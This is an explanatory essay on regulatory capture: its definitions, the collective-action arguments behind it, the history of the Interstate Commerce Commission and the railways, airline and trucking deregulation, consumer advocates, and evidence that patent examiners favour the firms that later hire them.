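# Regulatory capture: how standing regulators come to share the views of the firms they oversee

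## What regulatory capture is and how it can be recognised

Regulatory capture is the process by which a body that oversees an industry on the public's behalf comes to serve the industry instead. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1950s by studying American regulatory commissions, and economists took it up in the 1970s. Its best-known statement is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler, which holds that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation and that the regulation operates mainly for the industry's benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but it has been closely associated with the term ever since.

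The word "capture" suggests bribery, but the puzzling cases are those that can happen without it. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, alleging that its credit card late fees broke California law. While the case was in the courts, the federal agency that supervises national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law this meant that only South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card business because of the state's favourable rules, could limit the fees. Twenty-five states backed Smiley and fifteen backed Citibank. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC, which had sided with the bank. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, by the legal scholar James Kwak (2014), describes the episode as one of many over some two decades in which federal agencies gave different parts of the financial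 sector what they wanted. It is hard to determine whether that amounts to capture.

### A demanding definition

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), a collection of studies of American agencies, defines capture as occurring when an industry deliberately and repeatedly shifts its regulation, as written or as applied, away from the public interest and towards its own. This definition excludes a single bad decision, a policy that benefits both the firms and everyone else, and a windfall that the firms did nothing to obtain.

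Capture in this sense can produce more regulation or less. Stigler's generation worried about firms that use a regulator to keep out competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had allowed no new trunk line to start up between its creation in 1938 and the time Stigler wrote. In the opposite case, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms get the agency to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them. In the book's closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that this kind of industry pressure is now probably the more common.

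Moss and Carpenter also insist that capture comes in degrees. Let *B* be a regulation's benefit to the public, *K* its cost, and *C* the loss caused by industry influence. The regulation's net benefit is *B* − *K* without capture and *B* − *K* − *C* with it. Capture is weak if *B* − *K* − *C* is positive and strong if it is negative. (They allow for a threshold somewhat above zero, but the reasoning is the same.) Suppose a safety rule brings $100 million of benefit at a cost of $60 million. If influence destroys $15 million of the benefit, the public is still $25 million better off than with no rule, so repeal would be a mistake. If influence destroys $50 million, the public is $10 million worse off than with no rule, and would do better to abolish the rule or replace it entirely.

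The size of *C* alone does not determine whether capture is weak or strong, because a very valuable rule can still do good despite heavy interference, while slight interference can make a marginal rule harmful. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare, and report that credible evidence of strong capture is hard to find. If they are right, deregulation is usually the wrong response to a charge of capture. Even if they are wrong, deregulation is an odd remedy for corrosive capture, since it would give the firms more of what they wanted.

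### Why the firms turn up and the public does not

The standard explanation of how an industry gets its way starts with *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson. Olson argued that people who each act on their private interests will not necessarily act on an interest they share, and that in large groups they usually don't. Most social scientists had assumed that they would.

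Suppose relaxing a rule would save five firms $40 million each and cost 100 million people $5 each. The firms would gain $200 million and the public would lose $500 million, leaving society $300 million poorer. Informed voters, asked about this one question, would keep the rule. But if $5 million of lobbying raises the chance of relaxation by 30 percentage points, each firm can expect to gain $12 million from it, so a single firm would profit even if it paid for all the lobbying. A member of the public stands to lose $5. Finding out that the proposal exists takes time worth more than that, and one more letter of protest will almost certainly not change the outcome.

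Pooling the public's money does not solve the problem. A dollar from each person would raise $100 million to defend the rule, and everyone would be $4 better off if the defence succeeded. But anyone who kept the dollar while the others paid would be $5 better off, and one missing dollar would make almost no difference to a fund of that size. Everybody can reason this way, so the fund stays empty. Olson concludes that a large group will not act for its common interest, even when all its members agree on the goal, unless something compels them or rewards them separately for joining. Economists call the pattern concentrated benefits and diffuse costs.

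The numbers in the example are invented, but Stigler described a real case with a similar pattern. He estimated that American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, while a cash grant of $2.5 billion would have been just as attractive to the industry. The refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share cash with every new entrant.

According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from Olson the idea that compact producer groups have an advantage, and added an explanation of why politicians grant them favours. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries will have all ten working to elect someone more willing to grant them. The people slightly hurt by each favour do not form a voting bloc that could save the legislator's seat.

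This argument applies less widely than Stigler thought. Olson had already limited it to single industries dealing with their own special questions. Business as a whole is a large group with the usual trouble in organising, and Olson noted that it had failed to stop either progressive taxation or the growth of social-welfare legislation. The legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom, in *Corralling Capture*, goes further and finds little solid evidence for the theory in the political science literature, where diffuse interests often do well and concentrated ones sometimes lose badly. The airlines and truckers that Stigler's contemporaries cited as prime examples of industries that had captured their regulators lost their protection to deregulation soon afterwards. Lopsided stakes predict who will lobby an agency much better than they predict who will win.

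They probably matter most in decisions that few people see. An American agency making a formal rule must give notice and take comments, which gives opponents a chance to organise. Engstrom worries more about individual cases, and about decisions not to enforce, which courts seldom review. A standing regulator, a permanent body that continuously oversees the same firms, makes such decisions all the time, and the firm concerned is present for every one.

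### How contact can bend a regulator

Firms can influence such a body partly through its material interests. They can give political support to legislators, who then press the agency through the committees that control its powers and budget. Where staff move between the agency and the industry (the "revolving door"), an official who hopes for a better-paid job at a firm has a reason not to antagonise it. An agency that depends on fees from the firms it supervises may have a similar reason, especially when those firms can switch to another regulator and take their fees with them.

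Capture can also develop without self-interest. Repeated visits to the same site can change how strict an inspector is, and managers can change the firm's behaviour as they learn what the inspector looks for. Officials who share schooling, social standing and friendships with people in the industry can come to see its problems much as the industry does, which Kwak calls cultural capture.

The last channel is information dependence, where the regulator relies on a firm for the data, access or expertise it needs to judge that firm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where innovation is fast, the industry knows far more than its regulator and resources are concentrated in a few companies, with digital platforms and AI as prime examples. But relying on industry does not prove capture. Moss and Carpenter cite a formal model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty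 in which a regulator that sincerely pursues the public interest still makes decisions that favour the firms, because only the firms understand the subject. The public may be better off with that arrangement than with a ban or no oversight.

### Courts, agencies and self-regulation

How far these channels can operate depends on the form of oversight. The three common forms differ in who pays for them, who starts a case and how often the same people meet.

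| Form of oversight | Who pays | Who brings cases | How often the same parties meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Taxpayers, with each side bearing legal costs | Injured people, other firms or public prosecutors | Only when somebody brings a case |
| Government agencies | Taxpayers, or fees from the supervised firms | Mostly the agency's own staff | Continuously, often for decades |
| Self-regulatory organisations | The industry's members | The organisation's own staff | Continuously, and members may also help to run it |

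Richard Posner (2010), in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)*, treats the law of negligence, pollution and defective products as regulation by judges, who control conduct through the threat of liability. A court has no continuing relationship with a firm to protect and does not choose which firms to pursue, but it usually acts after the harm is done. Andrei Shleifer (2010), in *Efficient Regulation*, argues that agencies are so common because courts fail to settle disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially.

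Lopsided stakes are a problem in courts too. Engstrom points to evidence from many kinds of litigation that repeat players, parties who appear repeatedly in the same forum, tend to come out ahead. They have more money and, unlike a person who sues once, a reason to care about future cases. They can settle the cases likely to produce a bad precedent and fight those likely to produce a good one.

Self-regulatory organisations write and enforce rules for their own members, usually under the oversight of a government agency. Among regulators, they have the best access to the industry's knowledge but are also the least financially independent of it.

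### Testing a claim of capture

A list of channels shows how capture could happen. To show that it did, Carpenter and Moss ask for three things:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

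Accusers most often skip the first requirement, which is to say what good regulation would have looked like. Almost any policy has some public-spirited defence, so without that standard nobody can check the accusation. The defence of the late-fee rule is that freeing banks from fifty sets of state limits makes lending more efficient and credit cheaper. Kwak, though critical of the banks, concedes that this argument is plausible and that the OCC may just have been reading the statute. On the published facts, the episode fails the first test and perhaps the third, even though it looks like capture.

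Very few cases pass all three. Carpenter and Moss name the airline board as the closest American example, and even there they find effective industry action hard to prove. Philip Wallach, reviewing their book in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, takes this as a sign that the definition is exceptionally demanding. It is, but a looser standard would count nearly everything as capture, because the evidence people usually offer is that the industry gained.

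Gaining from a regulation is not by itself proof of capture, because every regulation moves money around and someone always benefits. Carpenter and Moss give the example of the American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large mills had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but the standard might equally have survived because changing any American regulation is difficult, or because the public supported it.

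It can even be unclear whether an industry has gained. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, by Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, gives the hypothetical example of firms that persuade a regulator to replace a proposed rule costing tens of billions of dollars with one costing billions. The firms are better off than under the first proposal but worse off than with no rule. If the first proposal was far too strict, the public may have lost nothing from the change.

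### What else could explain a lenient regulator

Officials may side with an industry because they honestly agree with it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers cited this as a classic case of incumbents shutting out competition. Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found that engineers had feared interference, manufacturers had feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs had not wanted to give up frequencies to commercial stations. Broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

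Sometimes the leniency comes from elected politicians. In a study of American mine safety that Wallach summarises, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that enforcement changed with the party in power and with public attention after accidents. They call this conditional forbearance, in which voters elect a government friendly to business and the agency enforces the rules more leniently. This is a better defence of the agency than of the political system, however. If the mine owners had bought the politicians, that would still be capture, because the definition in Carpenter and Moss also covers legislatures.

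Weak or contradictory law can produce the same result. Some officials at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, took bribes and lavish gifts. Christopher Carrigan nevertheless argues that corruption does not explain why the agency put energy production first. Legislators had given it aims that could conflict, and the public broadly supported more drilling. Bribery therefore does not prove that an agency has been captured, and capture can also happen without it.

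Regulatory failure can also come from a lack of resources or plain error. An agency with too few inspectors will miss violations everywhere, including at firms it dislikes. Coglianese adds laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence as possible causes. Kwak points out that a disaster does not prove the policy before it was foolish, since sensible gambles sometimes fail.

Each of these explanations would produce a different pattern. A staff shortage should ease when the budget grows, and political orders should change with elections. Honest mistakes should hurt the industry about as often as they help it, so a long run of errors in one direction needs a further explanation. More than one explanation may be true at once, so the third test requires only that the industry caused an appreciable part of the shift.

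### Does capture require intent?

The requirement of intent excludes bias that nobody planned. Suppose that bank examiners come to think like bankers after years of working beside them, though no banker planned it and no examiner gained by it. Their decisions favour the banks as surely as if they had been bribed, but under the strict definition this is not capture. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases, and accept the risk because they think false accusations are currently much more common than missed cases. For cultural capture, as for any other kind, they require that the firms set out to shape the regulator's thinking for their own benefit and that the public lost by it.

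Kwak accepts that cultural capture will often fall outside the definition, and that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it decided the outcome, since people always have several reasons for their beliefs. But Kwak replies that a government that guards only against self-interest will protect itself from bribes and not from any other form of influence. Engstrom objects that an industry that convinces regulators to think as it does may just have won the argument, and that a theory is hardly a theory if it cannot be used to distinguish persuasion from capture. Wallach also sees a political danger, because calling an agency captured lets critics dismiss its defenders as tools of the industry without showing what is wrong with the policy.

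Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on the purpose. Anyone who accuses a firm of corrupting its regulator should have to show that the firm meant to. Someone designing an agency has less need to know the firm's motives. If examiners grow lenient with time, moving them to another bank may help whether or not the first bank tried to win them over. The designer needs to know whether contact itself changes decisions. This can sometimes be measured by comparing the same inspector's decisions on a first and a fifth visit, or the decisions of an official who later joined the industry with those of colleagues who stayed.

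## The Interstate Commerce Commission and the railways

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to protect farmers and merchants from the railways. By the 1940s the railways were the Commission's most loyal defenders, and competing truck and barge companies complained that it favoured the railways. Bribery played no part in this change. In the best-known explanation, the change resulted partly from the Commission's early success, which makes the case relevant to any standing regulator.

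### How the Commission exchanged one set of supporters for another

Farmers in the 1880s complained that railways charged exorbitant freight rates and charged some customers more than others. The Supreme Court struck down state laws against these practices in 1886, so farmers and commercial shippers turned to Congress, which created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). The political scientist Huntington (1952) begins *The Marasmus of the ICC* ("marasmus" means wasting away) with the new agency's need for political support. To keep its budget and powers, an agency must have more support than opposition, and if its supporters weaken, it has to find others.

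For thirty years the Commission relied on the groups that had demanded its creation. The railways opposed it and the courts hampered it, until an act of 1906 gave it the power to set maximum rates. The railways made their first general request for higher rates in 1911, and the Commission refused it. It kept refusing requests, or granting a small fraction of what the railways asked for, even after wholesale prices began to rise sharply in 1916. The railways got no substantial relief until March 1918.

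The Commission then lost its earlier political support. It had ended the worst discrimination, and the railways had accepted regulation, so shippers had less reason to stay politically active. Farm groups lost power as cities grew, and the presidents of the 1920s had little interest in restraining business. Meanwhile, the Transportation Act of 1920 required the Commission to set rates that would give the industry as a whole a fair return on its capital, and gave it new powers over railway securities, construction, closures and mergers. It needed the railways' cooperation to do this work. Railway managers became its main political supporters, and Huntington argues that it kept their support by making decisions that benefited them.

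Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who became US attorney general in 1893, had predicted something like this in an 1892 letter advising a railway president against trying to abolish the Commission. Olney wrote that it would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people" (quoted in Huntington), and he expected it to lean further towards the railways as it aged. The letter is a prediction and does not show what the Commission did, though writers on capture often cite it as if it settled the matter. For much of the next quarter-century, the Commission fought the railways as hard as the courts allowed.

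The political scientist Marver Bernstein generalised from such histories in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), describing a commission's life cycle in four stages. In gestation, a long campaign against some abuse produces a law. In youth, the commission is zealous but inexperienced, and the firms' lawyers outmatch it. In maturity, the public has lost interest and the commission grows passive. In old age, it mostly protects the industry and its own routines. Revell (2000), in *Cooperation, Capture, and Autonomy*, quotes Bernstein's judgement that the ICC was the most obvious example of maturity and that its vitality and independence had "petered out" by the 1920s.

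Bernstein's scheme describes a pattern but does not explain it, since age alone does not make a commission decay. Huntington's account gives causes and leads to a different prediction. If commissions decay because they lose organised support, a commission whose original backers stay active should not decay, however old it gets.

### What the railways gave and what they received

Railway spokesmen praised the ICC more highly than most industries praise their regulators. One railway lawyer wrote a book to show how well the commission had done its duty. The trade paper *Railway Age* said that the ICC and the railways worked in "collaboration", whereas other agencies and their industries distrusted each other.

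The railways also defended the ICC. In 1950 the president proposed to concentrate administrative authority in the chairmen of six regulatory commissions, whom he would appoint. Railway witnesses dominated the Senate hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13. Huntington slightly exaggerates when he says that railway support saved the ICC from a change imposed on the other five. His own footnote records that the Senate also blocked the plan for the Federal Communications Commission that day, by a much narrower margin.

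In return, Huntington argues, the railways got higher rates. From 1924 to 1929 the Commission held freight rates at about 165% of their 1913 level, while wholesale prices had fallen back to about 140%. By 1932 wholesale prices had dropped more than 30% from their 1929 level, but freight rates had risen slightly. In 1945 the index of rates stood at 173.8 and the index of prices at 151.6. Huntington calls this gap the price of railway support. It had disappeared by 1950, when inflation had raised prices to 231.4 and rates to 229.5.

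The Commission's treatment of the railways' competitors is better evidence of capture. It gained control of trucking in 1935, and from 1937 to 1940 it required trucking companies, but not railways, to justify cuts to competitive rates. It also required truckers to base their rates on full costs, while railways could use variable costs alone. Suppose a load cost either carrier $60 in fuel and wages, and its share of fixed costs was $40. The trucker would have to charge $100, while the railway could charge just over $60 and recover the cost of its track from customers who had no alternative.

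Barge operators fared no better. Railways normally could not charge more for a short haul than for a longer one, which made it hard to cut prices only where boats competed. From 1930 to 1934 they asked the Commission for 136 exemptions to compete with water carriers. By April 1935 it had granted 88 and denied 19. Barge operators who complained in the mid-1930s about how the Commission set combined rail and barge rates did not get a decision until July 1948.

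The Commission was also slow to act against railways that fixed prices together. In 1932 the major western railways agreed on a procedure for settling rate disputes among themselves. Members of the Commission knew about the agreement for eleven years but did not make the railways file it, even though the law required it to be filed. The Justice Department learned of the agreement in 1943 and asked for a copy. Two weeks later the railways cancelled it.

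### Did the public lose?

Charles Morgan, the ICC's chief carrier research analyst, published a rebuttal, which he and Huntington debated point by point in *The ICC Re-Examined* in 1953. Morgan's best argument was that Congress had ordered much of what Huntington objected to. The 1920 act required the Commission to keep railway earnings adequate, and Morgan argued that it should judge rates by the railways' costs, which need not follow wholesale prices. The Commission also ruled against the railways at times. It ordered a 10% rate cut in 1922, refused the western lines an increase in 1926 and granted only a small part of what the railways requested in 1931. Morgan also pointed out that the freight index moves when the mix of goods changes, even if no rate does. Huntington conceded this, but thought the index was still good enough to show the change in policy after 1920.

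He also replied, more generally, that he had described whose interests the Commission served without judging whether its policies were wise. That omission weakens the case for capture more than he acknowledged. Without a standard of good policy, the record fails the first part of the three-part test. Higher rates may have saved railways that the public needed.

The decisions on trucks are harder to defend. Morgan replied that the Commission had demanded evidence for rate cuts in order to protect truckers from ruinous competition with each other. But in 1938 Congress applied the same language on burden of proof to trucks and railways, and for two more years the Commission departed from that standard in the railways' favour.

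Huntington's figures on the Supreme Court are weak evidence that the Commission favoured the railways. The Court sustained the Commission in about 93% of cases from 1936 to 1940, 82% from 1941 to 1945 and 74% from 1946 to 1950. Huntington took the fall as evidence that the Commission was declining because it depended on a declining industry. Morgan replied that the Commission had won 89% and 81% of the decisions in its two latest annual reports, and that reversals tend to cluster. Even if the decline was real, it shows that the Commission was losing authority, and agencies can lose in court for many reasons besides favouring an industry.

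Revell, a historian, doubts that outside pressure explains the Commission's behaviour even in the 1920s, when it had supposedly lost its independence. In a 1922 dispute over railway tracks at York, Pennsylvania, the most pro-railway opinion came from an appointee of Woodrow Wilson, a progressive president. In 1928, after years of conservative appointments, the Commission required one railway to keep sharing twelve miles of its main line with another. Revell concludes that the Commission's customs, procedures and precedents gave it considerable independence. This is a good reason not to read every decision as a favour to the railways, but the 1928 case set one railway against another, so it is weak evidence about how the Commission treated trucks and barges.

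### Stigler's regression

Huntington and Bernstein both thought the Commission began on the public's side. Stigler held that industries usually obtain their regulation themselves, and he compared criticizing the ICC for serving the railways to criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. The historian Gabriel Kolko had already argued, in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), that the railways themselves wanted federal control.

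Huntington's evidence on the Commission's founding in 1887 contradicts Stigler's theory. Farmers and shippers pressed for regulation, and the railways then resisted it for two decades. The extension to trucking in 1935 fits the theory much better. The Commission reported in 1932 that shippers had shown almost no demand for regulation of truck rates. The demand came mainly from the railways, which wanted minimum rates. The extension passed even though most truckers, the main farm organisations and most industrial shippers opposed it.

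Stigler tested his theory on an earlier set of rules, the weight limits that every state placed on trucks by the early 1930s. In two states the influence of the railways was plain. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. To look for a national pattern, Stigler fitted an equation to 48 states:

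*L* = 12.28 + 0.0336*F* + 0.0287*H* + 0.2641*R*

*L* is the weight limit for a four-wheel truck, in thousands of pounds. *F* is the number of farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers. Farmers with trucks would want higher limits. *H* is the average distance in miles that a state's railways carried freight. Trucks threatened railways mainly on short journeys, so the railways would have had more reason to push for strict limits where *H* was low. *R* is the percentage of the state's roads with a high-quality surface. Better roads can bear heavier trucks.

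All three coefficients have the sign Stigler expected. If two states have the same farm trucks and roads but the average rail haul is 100 miles longer in one, the equation predicts a weight limit 2,870 pounds higher there (100 × 0.0287 = 2.87 thousand). That is about an eighth of 24,000 pounds, a common limit at the time. The coefficient has a *t* value of 2.77, and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. The equation's *R*² is 0.502, so the three variables account for about half the variation between states.

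The fit is much worse for six-wheel trucks, where *R*² is 0.243. An extra 100 miles of rail haul is associated with a weight limit 7,880 pounds higher, but the coefficient for road quality has a *t* value of 1.15. Stigler's statement that all three variables are significant is therefore true only of four-wheel trucks.

The equation predicts a four-wheel limit of about 24,700 pounds for Illinois, close to the actual 24,000. For Louisiana, one of the states where the railways' influence was most obvious, it predicts about 19,600 pounds, far above the actual 13,400.

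A larger difficulty is that a public-spirited legislature could have produced the same pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese report Daniel Carpenter's objection that in a thinly settled state rail hauls are longer, because freight has further to travel, and a heavy truck endangers fewer people. Such a state might sensibly allow heavier trucks even if no railway had lobbied it. Stigler's equation includes neither population density nor any measure of lobbying. It does include road quality, to represent the public's interest in undamaged roads. The difference in road quality between Mississippi and Massachusetts raises the predicted weight limit by about 4,400 pounds, which is more than an extra 100 miles of rail haul adds.

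The regression is reasonable evidence that state limits varied with the interests of organised groups, but it cannot show that the railways caused the stricter limits, or that those limits were worse for the public. Stigler later wrote that one should infer the intended effects of a policy from its actual effects. *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, includes a reply by Carpenter, who shows that this inference is invalid. An unbiased regulator will know more about old firms than new ones and may rationally trust them more, which gives the old firms a lasting advantage that nobody intended.

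### The airlines, and the end of protection

The Civil Aeronautics Board allows a comparison that the ICC's critics lacked, because it regulated flights between states but not flights within a single state. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Susan Dudley notes that interstate flights cost much more per passenger mile than in-state flights. Some of the gap may reflect the routes, since in-state airlines flew mainly on busy ones in California and Texas. But the Board also controlled entry to the interstate market and admitted no new trunk airline after 1938, which gives a direct reason why established airlines could keep fares high.

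The ICC restricted entry to trucking in a similar way. Stigler counted more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences, yet the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1967, while truck freight grew enormously. Many truckers had fought regulation in 1935, but by 1970 trucking companies and their unionised drivers were its main beneficiaries, and the railways were in financial trouble.

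In the late 1970s and around 1980, Congress removed most controls on entry and prices in airlines, trucking and rail. It closed the Civil Aeronautics Board at the end of 1984 and the ICC at the end of 1995. Dudley puts the gains from deregulation at tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly for consumers.

Simple capture theory has trouble explaining this. If the industries had acquired regulation because they were organised and the public was not, they should have been able to keep it, since airlines, for example, were still few and their passengers still many. The economist Sam Peltzman, a student and later a colleague of Stigler, observes in an essay quoted by the blog Conversable Economist that over the same period Congress passed environmental and safety laws that nearly every affected industry resisted.

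In 1970 and 1971 Peltzman worked on the first attempt at transport reform, as part of a committee for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers that wanted more competition between trucks and railways. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while shippers and railways, who stood to gain, did little to support it. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that most congressional districts contained some truckers and a union branch, and that the plan had to be dropped, which it was. A few years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority, and by about 1980 Congress had enacted the committee's entire 1971 agenda.

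Peltzman attributes the reversal to inflation and to the losses of the Penn Central, a bankrupt railway that Congress had taken over. With inflation rising, a president could gain by pointing to a sector where prices were falling. The Penn Central's losses were costing taxpayers billions, so the cost of protection, which had been nearly invisible to voters, now appeared in the federal budget.

### Peltzman's revision and the historians' objection

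Peltzman had already loosened the theory in 1976. In his model, the regulator chooses a price *p* to maximise political support *M*(*p*, π), rather than simply giving the industry what it wants. Support falls as the price rises, because customers vote, and grows with industry profit π, because firms reward those who help them. The regulator raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support from customers as it would gain from firms.

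At the price that maximises the firms' profit, a small price cut costs them almost nothing, while customers gain from every cent. A regulator seeking support will therefore set the price below that level, even if customers are badly organised. The firms may still do far better than they would under competition. In the model, protection can also collapse once regulation no longer produces much profit to share, because keeping it then earns the regulator little support.

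In his later essays, Peltzman separates the creation of regulation from its operation. Industries often resist a new regulator, but once it exists they usually have a prominent part in what it does. He considers the theory's failure to separate the two a significant limitation, and admits that economists still lack a good account of why regulation begins and ends. The revision suits the ICC well because it allows for an agency that shippers demanded in 1887 and railways defended sixty years later, without assuming that the railways had planned it all.

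Historians have objected to the theory's account of the past. William Novak, writing in Carpenter and Moss's collection, argues that Americans worried about private interests corrupting public power long before economists studied the subject. Reformers built independent commissions partly because they believed that business already had too much influence over legislatures and courts. If Novak is right, a history that starts with regulation and then turns to capture leaves out the problem that regulation was meant to solve. His objection counts against Stigler's claim about the origins of regulation but leaves Huntington's account mostly intact, because an agency designed to resist private influence can still lose the supporters who made that resistance possible.

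### An organised counterweight

Huntington wanted to abolish the ICC as an independent body and put separate commissions for rail, road and water under the Secretary of Commerce, who would answer to a wider public. C. Dickerman Williams, a former general counsel of the Commerce Department, doubted that the department would be any less sympathetic to the railways. In 1953 he cited a newspaper report that the Secretary favoured a bill to speed up general rate increases, while the ICC opposed it.

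Stigler thought that preaching to commissioners was useless, and that only a change in their political support and rewards would change the commission. One way to change that support is to fund an opponent of the firms. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose a version of this, which they call tripartism, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). It gives a public interest group the right to see all the information that the regulator sees, to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. Firms might win over the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for the position.

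The ICC's history suggests that the right to appear at hearings achieved little by itself. The Department of Agriculture regularly appeared before the Commission on behalf of farmers, usually to oppose higher rates, and usually lost. In 1948 it asked the Commission to investigate whether poor management explained the railways' need for more money, but the Commission did not. Going to court worked better, though slowly. Opponents of the higher rail rates on grain that had reached Chicago by barge won in the Supreme Court in 1947, after about six years of litigation. The Commission then let the railways keep similar rates on other traffic, and the water carriers had to sue again.

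Many American states adopted a permanent version of the idea for electricity and other utilities in the 1970s and 1980s. They set up consumer advocates, public offices whose lawyers and economists argue for household customers when a utility asks to raise its rates. Before then, a 1962 study by Stigler and Claire Friedland had found no evidence that state regulation lowered electricity prices for consumers. Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller later compared electricity rate cases across states and found that commissions allowed utilities lower profits where there was a consumer advocate. In Florida, Stephen Littlechild found that settlements negotiated by the state's advocate accounted for most of the value of the rate reductions between 1976 and 2002.

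These results are encouraging, but states chose whether to create an advocate, and those that did may have been tougher on utilities anyway. Lower rates are also an incomplete measure of the public interest. An office that represents today's household customers has little reason to argue for a power line that will be needed in twenty years, and in a rate case the utility may be the only party that does.

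## Patent examiners and the firms that later hire them

The Interstate Commerce Commission may have favoured the railways for several reasons that nobody can now separate. The United States Patent and Trademark Office allows a cleaner test of one possible cause of leniency, an official's hope of a better-paid job. Many of its examiners leave after a few years to join law firms whose applications they used to judge. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examines the decisions they made before leaving. Its July 2024 revision reports that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

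### Why the patent office suits the purpose

A patent application consists mainly of claims, which define what others may not make or use without permission. The patent office sends each application to an "art unit", a group of examiners with a narrow speciality (one unit handles only the mechanical parts of disk drives). Within the unit, applications reach examiners almost at random. If examiners could choose, they might pick a favoured firm's strongest applications, and would then look lenient towards that firm without having lowered their standard.

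Examiners also have wide discretion. A supervisor must review their decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a rubber stamp, because supervisors have their own cases and an incentive to maximise their unit's output. An examiner usually begins by rejecting some claims. The applicant narrows them, and the process repeats until the examiner is satisfied or the applicant gives up. Nearly any application could become a patent if its claims were narrowed enough, so an abandoned application usually means that the examiner insisted on more narrowing than the applicant would accept.

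After two years, a patent examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 at 2024 rates. A patent agent, who needs no law degree, can expect $100,000 or more in most large cities, and a new patent attorney as much as $160,000. Some law firms advertise the former examiners on their staff. The patent office's letters to applicants have a cover sheet that names the examiner and the law firm, but not the company behind the invention. The examiner can therefore see which possible employer is handling the application, and the firm can see who decided it. The sheet for Google's 1998 application on PageRank, its method of ranking web pages, names Harrity & Snyder of Fairfax, Virginia, but not Google.

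### What the comparison measures

Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the protection that an examiner gives a firm with a simple equation:

*y* = θ*x* + η + ε

Here *y* is the protection granted and *x* is how much the examiner would like to work at the firm. The other two terms, η and ε, together make up what the examiner honestly believes the firm deserves. Capture, in their sense, means that θ is above zero, so wanting the job raises the protection granted. Capture is hard to detect because η, one part of the honest opinion, may be correlated with *x*. An examiner who admires a firm's work may grant it more patents and also want to join it, without any favouritism. Nobody can observe *x*, so the study uses the later hire as a sign of it and needs other evidence to rule out honest admiration.

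The data cover 1,023,669 patent applications from late 2001 to 2015, of which 63% succeeded. Examiners who later joined the patent profession decided 7% of the applications. Examiners were more likely to grant applications from firms that later hired them, by 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points depending on the statistical controls. The lowest estimate allows for both the examiner's general leniency and the firm's general success, so neither a lenient examiner nor a firm's habit of filing good applications can explain it. Suppose an examiner grants 70% of all applications, and a firm does 5 points better than average with examiners in general. The examiner should then grant about 75% of that firm's applications, but this estimate implies about 83.5% if the firm later hires the examiner.

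### Admiration, chance and local loyalty

Examiners might still grant more patents to a future employer because of something specific to that match, such as getting on well with the firm's lawyers. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore excluded the hiring firm and looked at its neighbours. Examiners cannot know in advance which firm will have a vacancy, but they probably know where they would like to live. They granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, which a good relationship with one firm's lawyers would not explain. With the fullest controls, the neighbours' advantage was 5.0 points, compared with 8.5 for the employer.

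The future employer's advantage also followed the job market, averaging 16 points in years of strong private-sector job growth and 7.4 in weak years. Examiners have no obvious reason to think better of a firm in a boom, but they do have more reason to please a possible employer, since firms hired three times as many examiners in years like 2005 as in years like 2009.

Causation might also run backwards. An examiner who received several good applications from a firm might grant them, come to think well of the firm and then apply for a job there. To test this, the study used the locations of the universities examiners had attended before deciding any cases. Examiners who left tended to join firms near their old universities, and while in office they had granted more patents to firms near those universities. Examiners who stayed had not granted more patents to firms near theirs. This counts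 against loyalty to a home region as the explanation, since those who stayed would presumably have felt it too.

The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents than the rest, which suggests that the firms had not deserved their extra patents. The examiners had also demanded less narrowing of the claims. Examination adds about 65 words to an application's shortest stand-alone claim, mostly as further restrictions, but it added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer when the firm later hired the examiner. Citations are a crude measure of quality, since a sound patent may attract few. But a lower standard, unlike honest admiration, would produce more grants, broader claims and fewer citations together.

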